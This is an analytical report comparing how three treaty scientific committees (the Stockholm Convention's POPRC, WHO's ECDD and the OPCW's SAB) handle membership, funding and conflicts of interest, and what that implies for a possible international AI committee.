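# Independence, membership and industry influence in treaty scientific committees, and what they imply for an AI committee

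## What the three committees do and what independence means

Treaty scientific committees are groups of experts who advise governments on technical questions under an international treaty. Some of these treaties have an open list, which names the items the treaty controls and can be extended by member states, with experts advising on the additions. Listing an item means adding it to the treaty's annex or schedule so that the treaty's controls apply to it.

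The Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee (POPRC) recommends chemicals for listing under the Stockholm Convention, a treaty on long-lived toxic chemicals. The Expert Committee on Drug Dependence (ECDD) of the World Health Organization (WHO) assesses substances for control under the UN drug conventions. The Scientific Advisory Board (SAB) advises the Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the Chemical Weapons Convention.

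No comparable committee exists for artificial intelligence. Governments that wanted one would have to decide who could sit on it, and the companies it would judge hold much of the knowledge it would need. The three treaty committees have faced similar problems, and their rules differ considerably.

### Why a treaty leaves its list open

If negotiators had fixed the Stockholm Convention's list of toxic chemicals, its controls would have stayed limited to what governments knew and could agree on in 2001. When governments adopted the treaty in May of that year, its annexes named 12 pollutants, including DDT. Since then, the Conference of the Parties (COP), the meeting of member states that takes the treaty's decisions, has listed all 22 pollutants that the POPRC recommended. That count is as of October 2025 and comes from *Summary report, 29 September* (2025) by the Earth Negotiations Bulletin,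 which reports on environmental negotiations.

Fluorinated chemicals show why one round of listing may not be enough. The POPRC recommended perfluorooctane sulfonic acid (PFOS) at one of its first four meetings, between 2005 and 2008. It recommended a related acid, PFOA, some years later, another, PFHxS, in 2019, and a group of related long-chain chemicals in 2024. A list that closed after PFOS would have missed the others. Drugs pose the same problem, perhaps faster. WHO's *47th Expert Committee on Drug Dependence documents* list eight substances for full review in October 2024, including four new synthetic opioids. None of the eight was then under international control.

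An open list also lets governments add substances without negotiating a new treaty for each one. For most Parties to the Stockholm Convention, a new listing takes effect automatically some time after the COP adopts it. Some can opt out, and others announced on joining that they would opt in case by case. A listing can have severe consequences for a manufacturer, because each Party must eliminate production and use of any chemical in Annex A, apart from specific exemptions, and limit trade in it (Centre for International Law, *2001 Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants*, 2001). Annex B restricts chemicals, and Annex C covers unintended by-products.

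Governments keep the final decision. They ask the experts narrower questions, such as whether a flame retardant builds up in seals or a new opioid acts like morphine, because these are matters of measurement that diplomats are badly placed to settle. The reason is presumably also political, since a government will find it easier to accept a ban on a chemical its own factories make if a standing committee has applied criteria that everyone agreed on before that chemical came up.

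### The three mandates

A POPRC review starts when a Party, meaning a state or a regional body such as the European Union that has joined the treaty, submits a proposal. The treaty's secretariat checks that the proposal contains the required information. The committee then screens the chemical against the Annex D criteria for persistence, accumulation in living things, long-range transport through the environment, and harm to health or the environment. If the chemical passes, the committee writes a risk profile to assess whether long-range transport is likely to lead to significant adverse effects, "such that global action is warranted". A lack of full scientific certainty must not block the proposal at this stage. If the committee finds that global action is warranted, it prepares a risk management evaluation, which covers possible control measures and their social and economic effects.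 It then recommends whether the COP should consider listing the chemical, and in which annex, and the COP makes the final decision.

The POPRC can also set a proposal aside. The Party may then resubmit it, and if the committee sets it aside again, the Party may challenge that decision before the COP, where governments can overrule the committee and order the review to continue. The stages of review can take years. The Stockholm Convention's *Twenty-second meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee* records that Norway and the European Union each proposed a brominated flame retardant for the September 2026 meeting, and that both proposals were only at the screening stage. The agenda also included a group of brominated dioxins, which are by-products of processes such as waste incineration. The committee had deferred the matter in 2025 and asked for more data because members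 disagreed over whether the evidence on long-range transport and human health was good enough for a risk profile.

The ECDD advises governments through WHO. The Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961 and the Convention on Psychotropic Substances of 1971 give WHO the task of assessing substances for control. A proposed revision of WHO's review guidelines (WHO, 2009) describes two steps. In a pre-review, the committee decides whether the available information justifies a critical review. In the critical review, it assesses how far the substance produces dependence, how likely people are to abuse it, what harm to public health would follow, and how useful it is as a medicine. The committee then advises WHO's Director-General, and WHO sends a recommendation to the Commission on Narcotic Drugs (CND), a UN body of states, which votes on it.

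This process differs from the POPRC's in two ways. First, the ECDD need not wait for a government, since WHO's secretariat or any committee member can propose a pre-review. Second, its main test compares a substance with drugs already on the schedules. Under the 1961 treaty, the committee asks whether the substance is liable to similar abuse and has similar ill-effects, or could readily be converted into one of those drugs. If the 1961 treaty does not fit, the committee turns to the criteria of the 1971 treaty. It considers medical usefulness throughout, because restricting a drug to prevent abuse may also keep it from patients. Its decisions can therefore affect commercial interests too, even though many of the substances come from clandestine laboratories. Carisoprodol, one of the eight substances up for review in October 2024, was a medicine.

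The SAB has a broader and looser task. Its terms of reference, in the OPCW's *Scientific Advisory Board* (2004), direct it to help the Director-General give member states specialised advice on science and technology. It reports on new developments, assesses methods for verifying that states comply, and looks at emerging technologies that inspectors might use. Only one of its functions concerns the listing of chemicals. It advises, "as necessary", on changes that states propose to the Annex on Chemicals, which names the chemicals subject to the treaty's verification measures.

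Under the Stockholm Convention, every proposal for a new chemical passes through the POPRC, and the drug conventions assign the scientific assessment to WHO. A proposal to change the Annex on Chemicals can apparently go ahead without advice from the SAB. The SAB is still good evidence on how a treaty body appoints scientists who have company jobs and what it expects them to disclose. But its members do not ordinarily consider whether an employer's product should be banned, so it is poor evidence on whether company employees would stay impartial on a listing committee.

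### What counts as a conflict of interest

The COP defined conflicts of interest for the POPRC in the Stockholm Convention's *Rules of procedure for preventing and dealing with conflicts of interest*. The definitions given here are the original ones; the COP has since revised the declaration that members sign, according to the Stockholm Convention's *POPRC Members*. A conflict of interest exists when the expert, the expert's partner, or the unit that employs the expert has a financial or other interest that "could unduly influence the expert's position" on the matter under review. Experts must declare any "real, potential or apparent" conflict. The rules do not separately define a real conflict, so the general definition has to cover it.

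The word "could" means that nobody has to show the interest changed the expert's mind. A chemist who owns a patent on the flame retardant under review has a conflict even if she would vote to ban it. A chemist whose laboratory depends on the manufacturer's grants may also have one, even if he personally receives nothing from them. An interest can also bias an expert towards a ban, for example if she owns shares in a firm that sells a substitute.

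An apparent conflict is an interest that "would not necessarily influence the expert" but could lead others to question the expert's objectivity. For example, a toxicologist's past unpaid advisory post at the manufacturer may have no influence on him now, but a campaign group may still question it. Including this category protects the committee's reputation more than its judgement, which fits the COP's stated aim of safeguarding "confidence in the integrity of the process".

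The Stockholm Convention rules define a potential conflict more oddly, as any interest about which a reasonable person could be unsure "whether or not it should be reported". In ordinary speech, a potential conflict is one that has not arisen yet but might, for instance if an expert were about to apply for a job at a chemical company. The rules' definition reads more like an instruction to declare an interest when in doubt than a type of conflict. Its practical benefit is that an expert cannot easily excuse an omission by saying the case was unclear.

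### Independent of whom?

Whether an interest counts under these definitions depends on who the tie is with. The Stockholm declaration covers ties that the expert, or the unit that employs them, has with "commercial entities", which include companies, trade associations and any other body with commercial interests. An ordinary government department is not a commercial entity.

A POPRC member might work in the industry ministry of a country that makes most of the world's supply of some pesticide. If she owns no shares and has never worked for a chemical company, and her office takes no company money, she has no commercial tie to declare when that pesticide comes up for review, although her employer may badly want it kept off the list. The rule protects her independence from companies but not from her government. Some government interests might still be declared. A conscientious member could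 mention her ministry under the form's final question, which asks about anything else that might affect objectivity, and a state-owned pesticide factory would probably count as a commercial entity. However, the Stockholm Convention's *Establishment of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee* describes the members as "government-designated experts", and their declarations reach the secretariat through the governments that designated them.

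Members' ties to their governments can also be useful. In 2025 the COP listed three chemicals on the committee's advice but added exemptions that the committee had not recommended. At the POPRC meeting that autumn, Lamin Jaiteh, the member from The Gambia, said that political considerations at the COP will differ from scientific ones and urged his colleagues to explain the evidence to their own national delegations, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. Members with contacts in their ministries can do that, while academics without such contacts would be freer to speak, but fewer officials might listen to them.

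The SAB is arranged in nearly the opposite way. States nominate candidates, but members serve "in their individual capacity as independent experts". The terms of reference expressly allow members from chemical companies, and also allow them from defence and military organisations. Independence from governments is therefore a rule about how members should act, and we can infer little from it about who pays them. The Trench's *Constructive ambiguity, or the insertion of science review in the CWC*, an essay on a disarmament website, traces the board to a 1987 French proposal for a scientific council that would keep the future treaty adaptable. Two years later France argued that science transcends national interests and could supply an objective assessment. Negotiators left the details vague enough for everyone to accept. The essay draws on the account of Kathleen Lawand, a legal officer in the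 OPCW's first year. She says the neutrality of science became an issue only afterwards, when states had to write the board's terms and protect it from governments and from the OPCW's own decision-making organs.

On paper, the ECDD comes closest to combining the two. WHO's Director-General chooses its members, and under the guidelines in WHO's 2009 proposal, industry research scientists may advise working groups but are not invited to the committee's meeting. How well this works in practice depends on who the members are and what other paid work they do, which the invitation rule does not cover.

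A committee that keeps its distance from companies gets less information from them. At the same 2025 meeting Timo Seppälä, the Finnish member of the POPRC, said that several countries had asked the COP for exemptions that the committee had never considered. Some had examined their own uses of the chemicals only after the committee had finished, and in other cases sectors such as defence had not supplied the information. He added that several industry sectors take no part in the committee's work, and he recalled a risk management evaluation that had left out industry data. The International Pollutants Elimination Network, a campaign group that attends as an observer, was more critical of the same exemptions, saying that many had no justification and that countries had added them "just in case". Both complaints may be right, because a committee that doesn't know how a product is used will miss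 some exemptions that are needed and struggle to show that others are unjustified.

All three bodies let company scientists take part in some way, whether as invited experts, as advisers to a working group or, on the SAB, as full members. They probably could not avoid this, since the people who know a product best often work for its maker.

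## How members are nominated and appointed, and where they work

A company scientist can get a seat on the POPRC or the SAB only if a government nominates them. For the ECDD, WHO's Director-General chooses the members after consulting the authorities of each expert's country.

### The POPRC picks countries before people

Member states have divided the POPRC's 31 seats by region. According to the Stockholm Convention's membership page, African states have eight seats, Asian and Pacific states eight, Western European and other states seven, Latin American and Caribbean states five, and Central and Eastern European states three. "Western European and other states" is a UN grouping that includes countries such as Australia and New Zealand.

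The COP adopts a list of Parties that it invites to nominate members. Each of those Parties designates an expert in "chemical assessment or management", and the COP receives the candidates' CVs. The COP considers geography, gender and the balance between types of expertise when it confirms the appointments. Every member signs a declaration of interests before taking part. Terms last four years, and members may serve no more than two in a row.

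Governments therefore decide which countries will have seats before they know who will fill them, which makes the balance of expertise hard to control. If most of the invited countries designated pesticide regulators and none designated a specialist in how chemicals travel through the atmosphere, the COP could refuse to confirm some of them. But it would be rejecting named individuals whom governments had already chosen, and diplomats presumably try to avoid that. The wording "assessment or management" also suits officials, because someone who runs a national chemicals register is an expert in chemical management even if they have never measured pollutants in wildlife.

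Terms run in two staggered batches. After the committee's tenth meeting, the Stockholm Convention's COP appointed 17 experts and listed 14 Parties to nominate the next group, 31 in total. If that pattern has held, 17 terms should have begun in May 2026. But the Stockholm Convention secretariat's papers for the committee's 2025 meeting record that the twelfth COP, held in April and May of that year, appointed only 15 experts for terms from 5 May 2026 to 4 May 2030. The difference matches the two Central and Eastern European seats that governments left undecided at that COP.

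Two unfilled seats are a small gap in a committee of 31, but Central and Eastern Europe has only three seats and would have been down to one member from May 2026 unless governments filled the gap in the following year. The quota reserves the seats for the region, so the COP cannot give them to a well-qualified chemist from somewhere else. If they stayed empty, the committee would have fewer people who know how factories in those countries use a chemical, and members already complain that they hear too little about uses before they recommend a ban.

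Appointing members in batches also means that up to 17 can change at once. Reviews take years, so some members inherit a draft that others wrote. The committee deferred the brominated dioxins in 2025, and they were back on the agenda in September 2026, at the first meeting after the new terms began. Fewer than 15 members may have been new at that meeting, since some of the 15 could have been starting a second term.

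### The ECDD starts again for each meeting

WHO recruits members for all its expert committees in two steps. Its *Regulations for Expert Advisory Panels and Committees*, as amended up to 2002, first provide for advisory panels, which are standing pools of specialists in a field who send WHO technical information and give advice when asked. Anyone with relevant qualifications or experience is eligible, once WHO has consulted the national authorities concerned. The Director-General appoints panel members for up to four years, and the regulations set no limit on renewals.

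In the second step, the Director-General decides how many experts a committee meeting needs and usually picks them from one or more panels. Experts are members of the committee for that meeting only, so the ECDD has no standing membership, although WHO can invite the same people repeatedly.

According to the introduction to the regulations, small groups are cheaper and work better, but they cannot cover every branch of knowledge and every part of the world. A small committee can still contain the right specialists if WHO selects members to suit each agenda. For the October 2024 meeting, whose agenda included four new synthetic opioids, WHO could look for opioid specialists. The POPRC cannot adapt in this way, because the same 31 people have to deal with a flame retardant, a pesticide and a by-product of waste incineration.

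Choosing members afresh for each meeting also makes it easy for WHO to avoid some conflicts of interest. If a pharmacologist has consulted for the maker of a medicine under review, WHO can leave her out of that meeting and invite her to a later one on other drugs. On the POPRC, a member with a similar tie keeps the seat for four years, so the committee has to handle the conflict during the meeting.

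The drawback is that a great deal depends on the Director-General, who is supposed to weigh regional representation, gender, the balance between developed and developing countries, different schools of thought and the mix of disciplines. The regulations attach no numbers to any of these, so almost any sensible selection would satisfy them. The Director-General can also end a panel appointment early if WHO's interests require it, and must report this to the Executive Board, one of WHO's governing bodies. However, the Director-General can decline to invite someone again without reporting it or giving reasons.

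Members may not take instructions from any government or from any authority outside WHO, but an expert who wants another invitation still has a reason to stay on good terms with WHO's staff. It is hard to know how much this matters in practice. Most experts have careers elsewhere and would lose little by not returning, and the regulations do not show that any Director-General has used invitations to reward or punish experts. Still, a government or company that wanted to influence the ECDD's composition would need to persuade only one office.

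### The SAB combines state nominees with a real choice

The SAB has 25 members. Under the OPCW's terms of reference, each member state may nominate one or more experts, and the Director-General chooses members from the nominees in consultation with states. Only citizens of states that have joined the Chemical Weapons Convention are eligible. Members serve three-year terms and may serve two consecutively.

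The Director-General considers candidates' publications, professional record, distinctions and international experience, and gives preference to people who already know how the treaty works in practice. The board should cover a wide range of scientific fields and balance research, development and applications. States are entitled to a "fair distribution of appointments from the regions", but no region has a fixed number of seats. The terms do not mention gender, although member states have since called for more women on the board. In 2025, women held both the chair and the vice-chair for the first time.

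Under this arrangement, the Director-General has more candidates than seats, unlike the COP when it fills the POPRC. If four countries each nominate a specialist in detecting nerve agents and a fifth nominates a chemical engineer, the Director-General can appoint one detection specialist and the engineer. But even a brilliant industrial chemist cannot join the board unless a government nominates them.

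The looser regional rule has given Africa a smaller share of the board than it has of the POPRC, and the Western group a larger one. Of the 23 members who attended the board's session in April 2025, three (13 per cent) came from African countries (Algeria, South Africa and Tunisia), while Africa has 26 per cent of the seats on the POPRC. Eight (35 per cent) came from the Western group, which has 23 per cent of the POPRC's seats. This counts Türkiye in the Western group, as the UN does for elections. The two members missing from the April list could shift the board's figures a little, but they could not bring Africa up to its POPRC share.

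### Who actually sits on the SAB

The terms of reference also name universities and research institutions as places to recruit from, as well as chemical companies and defence bodies. The OPCW published biographies of all 25 members as of January 2023, and its *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board at Its Thirty-Ninth Session* (2025) gives the institutions of the 23 who took part that April. The table sorts the members in both lists by main employer.

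| Main employer | January 2023 (all 25 members) | April 2025 (23 participants) |
|---|---|---|
| Defence laboratory, agency or academy | 9 | 10 |
| University | 7 | 6 |
| Civilian public research institute | 3 | 3 |
| Ministry, regulator or other civilian government body | 3 | 2 |
| Police or security college | 1 | 1 |
| Company | 1 | 1 |
| European Union programme | 1 | 0 |

Some of these classifications are debatable. The defence row for 2025 includes a professor at South Korea's military academy, an Argentine officer who had retired from her country's defence research institute, and the chief scientist of Protechnik Laboratories, which supports the South African armed forces. The Turkish member is in the university row but works in a department of medical defence against chemical and other weapons, so the defence total could reasonably be 11. Seven members were due to leave at the end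 of 2025, so the board's composition has since changed.

The only company employee on either list is Catharina Müller-Buschbaum, who appears on both. She is a managing director at the consulting firm Accenture and previously worked for the chemicals manufacturer Evonik. In 2025 she also chaired the board's working group on AI. Nobody on either list worked for a private chemical manufacturer at the time, although the industry was invited onto the board under its rules.

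The nomination rule may explain part of this. A foreign ministry that needs an expert on chemical weapons will probably look first at the laboratory that the state already pays to detect them. The preference for candidates who know the treaty also favours that laboratory's staff, because they train inspectors, analyse samples and advise on declarations. The four people on the 2025 list who were not on the 2023 list came from the military academy, the Turkish university department, a Chilean university and Malaysia's national authority for the treaty, so the new appointments did not bring in manufacturers either.

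The other likely explanation is that defence laboratories know more about the subject. Norman Govan, the British member, was the senior scientific adviser for the decontamination of Salisbury and Amesbury after the 2018 Novichok nerve agent attack. His employer, the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, cited that role when it announced his appointment (Dstl, 2020). Probably no company could have supplied someone with the same experience.

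The two explanations lead to different expectations for AI. If governments nominate their own employees out of habit, an AI committee with the SAB's rules might also have very few company scientists, even if those rules expressly allowed them. If governments nominate experts wherever they work, the same rules could fill an AI committee with employees of the companies it was meant to judge. The SAB's record doesn't show which explanation is right, because in chemical defence the state nominates the members and is also the main employer of experts.

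### What an employer's name leaves out

A count by main employer also leaves out ties of both kinds. At least four of the 25 members in January 2023 had worked for companies or founded them, although only Müller-Buschbaum appears in the company row. Bartosz Grzybowski, a chemistry professor who develops software for planning chemical synthesis, had started several companies and advised industrial and governmental bodies. Fengxia Sun, a professor at a Chinese university, had been chief scientist and chief technology officer at Chinese pharmaceutical firms. Moussa Sehailia, of an Algerian public research centre, began his career at AstraZeneca.

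None of this makes them unsuitable. A board needs experience like Sun's in scaling up production processes to judge whether a factory could make something dangerous. But a rule barring only current company employees would have excluded just one of the four.

Government ties are more common. According to the OPCW's biographies, at least six members in 2023 belonged to, advised or otherwise supported their country's national authority, the office that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention at home. Two of the six were university professors, so their employers alone would not have revealed the connection. Sun, one of the two professors, had also assisted OPCW inspections at declared chemical plants in China. Members serve in a personal capacity, but someone who advises a national authority seems likely to keep its interests in mind at meetings in The Hague. Such a person will also know better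 than most where the treaty's rules are hard to apply.

Similar figures for the POPRC would show how often its members are ministry officials. Its membership page lists seats by region but not employers, so a count would have to start from the CVs sent to the COP, which include a set for the 15 experts whose terms began in 2026. A count for the ECDD would have to go meeting by meeting, since each meeting has its own members. The table therefore supports conclusions only about the SAB.

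Not every government-designated expert on the POPRC works for a government. The Stockholm Convention's *List of Participants* (2006), from the committee's second meeting, lists both a civil servant and an academic. Armenia's member, Anahit Aleksandryan, headed the hazardous substances and waste division of the Ministry of Nature Protection. Australia's, Ian Rae, was an honorary professorial fellow in the history and philosophy of science at the University of Melbourne. Two members from twenty years ago are not evidence of the proportions today, but they show that under the same rule one government can choose a civil servant and another an academic. The appointment rules themselves apparently would not stop a government from choosing someone from a chemical company.

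### Who can afford to serve

WHO does not pay its panel members, but it reimburses their travel and gives them a daily allowance when it invites them to a meeting. Members it has not invited may ask to attend as observers at their own expense.

The OPCW's arrangement is similar. When member states set up the SAB, they decided that the regular budget would cover travel and daily expenses for one annual meeting and that any other meeting must take place at no cost to the organisation. The decision mentions no fee.

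Members of both bodies therefore need an employer who will keep paying their salary while they read papers and attend meetings. Universities and government laboratories can usually do this, and they gain some prestige from it. A freelance consultant or a chemist at a small firm would find it harder. A large manufacturer with a product under review could easily spare someone, so unpaid service does not protect against company influence and, if anything, screens out the people from industry who have the least at stake.

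The SAB has too much work for one annual meeting, and the rest of its activity depends on donations. The OPCW's document list includes calls for contributions to the board's trust fund in 2015, 2017, 2018, 2021 and 2022. Kuwait has given €70,000, and Mexico and the Philippines contributed shortly before the April 2025 session. The European Union and the United States paid for the two working groups then under way, and the board reported that this funding made the groups' work possible.

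Donors' money can affect which questions the board studies in depth, even if the donors sought no influence over the groups' conclusions, because a topic that interests no donor may have to wait. Under the OPCW's terms of reference, the Director-General decides whether to create a working group, in consultation with the board, but the budget rule means someone else has to pay for its meetings. This might matter more for an AI committee than for chemical weapons, since the countries and companies with the most money to offer would often be the ones under review. A regular budget that covered all meetings would remove the problem, if governments were willing to pay for it.

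Travel funding can also affect who chooses the board's leaders. Members who could not come to The Hague in April 2025 could follow the session by video. But the board elected its chair and vice-chair for 2026 in a private meeting without interpretation, and only members attending in person took part. They agreed by consensus, so a few more participants might not have changed the result, but in a contested election, members who could not travel would have had no say.

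The secretariat's resources matter too, because its staff prepare and organise the board's work. At the same session, the board asked the OPCW to keep strengthening its scientific staff and to recruit more people who understand emerging technologies. Experts who give a few weeks a year, unpaid, cannot do all the groundwork. If the staff cannot do it either, the committee will rely more heavily on finished analyses from outsiders, often companies or well-funded governments.

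### Bringing in experts who have no seat

No committee of 25 or 31 people can cover every subject it considers, so all three bodies have ways to bring in expertise without adding members.

The POPRC can invite outside experts from a roster to support its work. Parties designate these experts and note their fields or the particular substances they know about. The roster helps when a proposal concerns a chemical that none of the 31 members has studied. However, it depends on governments, as the seats do, so a country's one good specialist on a flame retardant will not be on it if her government prefers not to designate her.

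WHO already has a pool of experts in its advisory panels. Under the regulations, it sends the agenda to panel members who know the subject but are not invited to the meeting, and it can ask them for written contributions. A committee can also have consultants and temporary advisers, whom WHO should choose, where possible, from countries that have no member on the committee. These advisers can provide some of the geographic balance that regional quotas provide on the POPRC.

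The SAB's temporary working groups work for months or years and write their own reports. The Director-General sets up each group for a fixed period to address a specific question. A board member must chair it. The other members can be people from states' lists or people whom the board or any of its members has suggested, provided they are citizens of a member state. The SAB can therefore bring in an expert whom no government has nominated, though the Director-General still makes the appointment. Past groups have dealt with verification, the convergence of chemistry and biology, investigative science and the analysis of biological toxins.

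Groups like the one on chemical forensics, which studies how to trace a chemical to its source, can spend much more time on a question than the full board can. That group had a two-year mandate, six planned meetings and four subgroups, each with its own technical area. By April 2025 it had met four times and heard many outside speakers. Its chair, Anne Bossée, manages the French defence laboratory that analyses samples for the OPCW. She reported to the board that laboratories lacked reference data and that security rules kept some of them from using AI tools hosted on the internet, practical obstacles that people inside such laboratories notice first.

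The group's report goes to the full board, which considers it before advising the Director-General. Specialists can so write most of the technical analysis, while the 25 members make the final decision on what to recommend. How independent that decision is depends on whether the members understand the subject well enough to disagree with the specialists. On chemical forensics, several members run laboratories that do the same kind of work. If nearly all the expertise on a subject were in the working group, the board's review could easily become a formality.

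## What members must declare and who judges a conflict

Members of all three committees must disclose outside interests that might affect their judgement. A POPRC member gives her declaration to her own government, which forwards it to the treaty's secretariat. ECDD members send theirs to WHO staff, and SAB members send theirs to the OPCW's Director-General. These recipients have different powers, so an expert could lose her vote on one committee over a consultancy that would not affect her role on another.

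### What POPRC members declare

The Stockholm Convention's COP adopted the POPRC's conflict rules in 2005 (decision SC-1/8) and approved a revised declaration form in 2009 (part of decision SC-4/20). The items below come from the original form, which is annexed to the 2005 decision.

Members declare patents and shares only if they still hold them. A patent counts if it covers a substance or technology related to the review, and shares count if the company has an interest in the subject. Shares in a general mutual fund don't count, because the member has no say in what the fund buys.

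Members must declare other ties for four years after they end. A member must name any company in which she has held a job, consultancy, directorship or other position during that time, paid or unpaid, if the company has an interest in the subject. She must also declare paid work or research that such a company commissioned, and grants or other support, even if only her department benefited. The duty also covers current job negotiations and any support she expects to receive. The same rules apply to ties with a company that makes a competing product.

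The form covers the member, her partner and the "administrative unit" that employs her. The decision does not define that unit, which for a university scientist could be a laboratory, a department or the whole university. The wider readings would be hard to comply with, since a professor may not know what grants her colleagues in another faculty hold.

One question, much broader than the others, requires members to report any professional relationship in the past four years with a company that makes, distributes or sells chemicals or pesticides, or with a body that represents such companies. This applies even if the company has no connection to the agenda. For example, a chemist who advised a solvent manufacturer must report it even if the committee is reviewing only pesticides.

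Members give the company's name and the nature of the interest but need not state amounts. An entry such as "Consultancy, ended 2024" could describe an afternoon's advice for a small fee or a contract that provided half the expert's income. SC-1/8 calls for a case-by-case assessment of all the relevant circumstances, so whoever assesses the form will often have to ask for the amount.

Members must disclose their activities every year and report any company funding for their participation in the committee. The COP evidently did not ban such funding outright. But members may not accept gifts, hospitality or other benefits from anyone likely to have dealings with the committee, so a manufacturer with a chemical under review probably could not pay for a member's plane ticket.

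SC-1/8 also bars members from acting as paid intermediaries in dealings with the committee and from profiting from non-public information. After leaving, they may not take "improper advantage" of their former office. But the decision sets no cooling-off period before a former member can work for a company the committee has judged. A member could apparently join a manufacturer the week after her term ends, provided she had declared the negotiations and did not exploit her former position.

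### Who can act on a POPRC declaration

Governments are mainly responsible for preventing conflicts and must exercise due diligence before designating an expert. If the secretariat has doubts about the expert's form, it discusses them with the government and can refer the case to the Bureau, which consists of the COP's president and vice-presidents. The Bureau then makes a recommendation to the government. A government that disagrees can take the matter to the full COP.

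The first check therefore falls to officials who may have reasons to overlook a conflict. A country that exports a pesticide might value an expert because he knows the manufacturer well, and its officials would then see the tie they are screening for as a qualification. If an AI committee copied this rule, officials in the countries that host the leading AI companies would be in the same position.

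Once the COP has appointed an expert, the secretariat can raise a suspected conflict with the expert and, if it sees fit, with the expert's government. The Bureau can recommend that the COP temporarily suspend the expert from some or all of the committee's work. Only the COP can order the suspension, and it must wait until its next session. InforMEA, a UN website on environmental treaties, lists the next COP meetings for 2027. Under this procedure alone, a conflict that surfaced in June 2025, just after the previous COP, would have stayed unresolved through the committee's meetings in autumn 2025 and September 2026.

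The committee's original terms of reference also reserved individual conflict cases involving members for the COP. The committee decided only cases involving the outside experts it invited, according to the Stockholm Convention.

The secretariat keeps the declarations, and the COP, its Bureau and its subsidiary bodies may see them where appropriate. Members must behave in a way that "will bear the closest public scrutiny", but the public may not see the declarations, so outsiders have little information for judging members' conduct. If someone questions the objectivity of a particular meeting, the COP sets the terms for releasing more information.

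### The 2008 debate

The committee discussed these rules in October 2008, at a meeting where it was also bitterly divided over the insecticide endosulfan. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 October 2008* (2008), the committee's chair, Reiner Arndt of Germany, stressed that no conflict of interest had arisen so far and proposed a procedure in case one did. Members would meet in closed session before each meeting to discuss possible conflicts. A member with a conflict could either stay out of both the discussion and the vote on that item, or join the discussion and abstain from the vote.

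Sweden, Switzerland, Japan and Ecuador supported him, and Japan preferred to let the member join the discussion. There is a good argument for this, since a member with a tie to the manufacturer may understand the product better than anyone else in the room. But the committee had until then made every decision by consensus, and in a body that rarely votes, a member who joins the discussion and then abstains gives up little influence.

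An observer from the United States wanted open sessions with written reports of their outcomes. The committee kept the sessions closed. Members can probably discuss a partner's job or shareholdings more frankly in private, but outsiders cannot tell whether members had no conflicts or did not mention them.

The representative of the International Pollutants Elimination Network claimed that a conflict was occurring "in plain sight of the Committee", apparently with the aim of derailing the review of a chemical. Her claim contradicted the chair's, and the Earth Negotiations Bulletin does not record whom she meant. She called for the committee to publish declarations and to add examples of each type of conflict to the form. Ecuador agreed that declarations should not be confidential and offered to draft amendments.

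According to the Bulletin, the examples in Ecuador's written proposal included research grants from industry, papers written jointly with industry and seats on industry advisory committees. Sierra Leone and India doubted that the text would add anything, and the secretariat pointed out that the rules already contained examples. Those examples largely covered grants and advisory posts but not joint papers, which can create a close working relationship without any payment or formal position. A toxicologist who had written five papers with a manufacturer's staff could have answered the form's specific questions without mentioning the papers.

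India then suggested that the rules should also cover members' activities with non-governmental organisations, and the World Chlorine Council, an industry body, supported the suggestion. India had a point, because a member who has spent years helping a campaign group call for a ban may find it as hard to change her mind as a company's consultant would. The definition of a conflict in SC-1/8 already covers "financial or other" interests, so the usual objection that she gains no money from a ban does not rule out a conflict. The form is narrower because it concerns ties to commercial entities. Still, including campaign work could discourage many scientists with no financial stake in the outcome from serving, and an industry body had an obvious interest in that result.

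The campaign network's representative said that many civil society organisations looked beyond financial interests and that covering other kinds of interest would win their confidence. She suggested recording Ecuador's proposal in the meeting report and returning to it later, and Ecuador agreed. The committee then adopted its draft decision unchanged, with the closed session and a revised form but without publication or the new examples. It also asked the secretariat to analyse members' declarations for the next COP, so that governments could judge how well the rules were working.

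### A decision for each chemical

In 2009 the COP accepted the committee's changes but suggested that the chair consult the COP's president and the convention's executive secretary whenever a member had a conflict of interest. The committee took up this suggestion in October 2010. The paragraph it recommended for its terms of reference, reproduced by InforMEA, keeps the closed session and directs the chair to consult those two officials "with a view to making a decision" on the member's part in work on a particular chemical.

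The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 11–15 October 2010* (2010) records that Arndt told members that anyone with a conflict could attend the item concerned as an observer but could not take part in the decision. He no longer let the member choose between leaving the discussion and merely abstaining. The restriction is still fairly mild, because observers often speak at the committee's meetings and can join its contact groups, so the expert could presumably go on arguing about the chemical. She would lose her vote and her place in the drafting groups, which only members may join.

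The COP adopted amendments to the terms of reference in April 2011, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 25–29 April 2011* (2011). InforMEA's *Operation of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee* (2011) lists the decision as SC-5/11, and the Stockholm Convention's secretariat includes it among the changes to the paragraphs on conflicts. If the COP kept the recommended wording, three people can now decide a member's role on one chemical within days, and the slower route through the COP matters mainly for suspensions.

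The recommended paragraph does not make clear whether the chair decides after consulting the two officials or all three decide together. It also has no separate rule for when the chair has a conflict, which is a more serious gap because the chair starts the process.

At the same 2010 meeting, Colombia asked whether belonging to a government was itself a conflict of interest. Masa Nagai, the convention's legal adviser from the UN Environment Programme, replied that the COP appoints members and that they answer to it, not to their governments. That settles a member's formal duty, but the COP cannot protect the job of a civil servant whose minister wants a chemical kept off the list.

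### How WHO's staff assess experts

WHO collects declarations directly from experts, and its own staff judge them. An expert on an advisory panel completes the form before joining, so that WHO can identify broad interests, and again before each meeting. The second declaration covers that meeting's agenda, and if experts are to assess several substances, the organisers should attach a list of them. An expert invited to an ECDD meeting on eight drugs can then check her ties to the maker of each one.

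The 2014 version of WHO's form resembles the POPRC's in several ways. Experts report employment, consulting and research support from the past four years, along with current investments and patents. They need to report investments only if these total more than US$5,000, and non-monetary support, such as equipment or paid travel, only if it is worth more than US$1,000. The questions also cover the expert's partner and children, and the question on research support covers the expert's research unit as well. Experts must separately report any tie to the tobacco industry in the past four years, even if it is irrelevant to the meeting.

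WHO asks for the value of an interest, and if an expert leaves it out, staff assume the interest is significant. An expert who will not give details must at least say that a conflict may exist, and WHO can then exclude her. An expert who refuses to complete the declaration form cannot take part.

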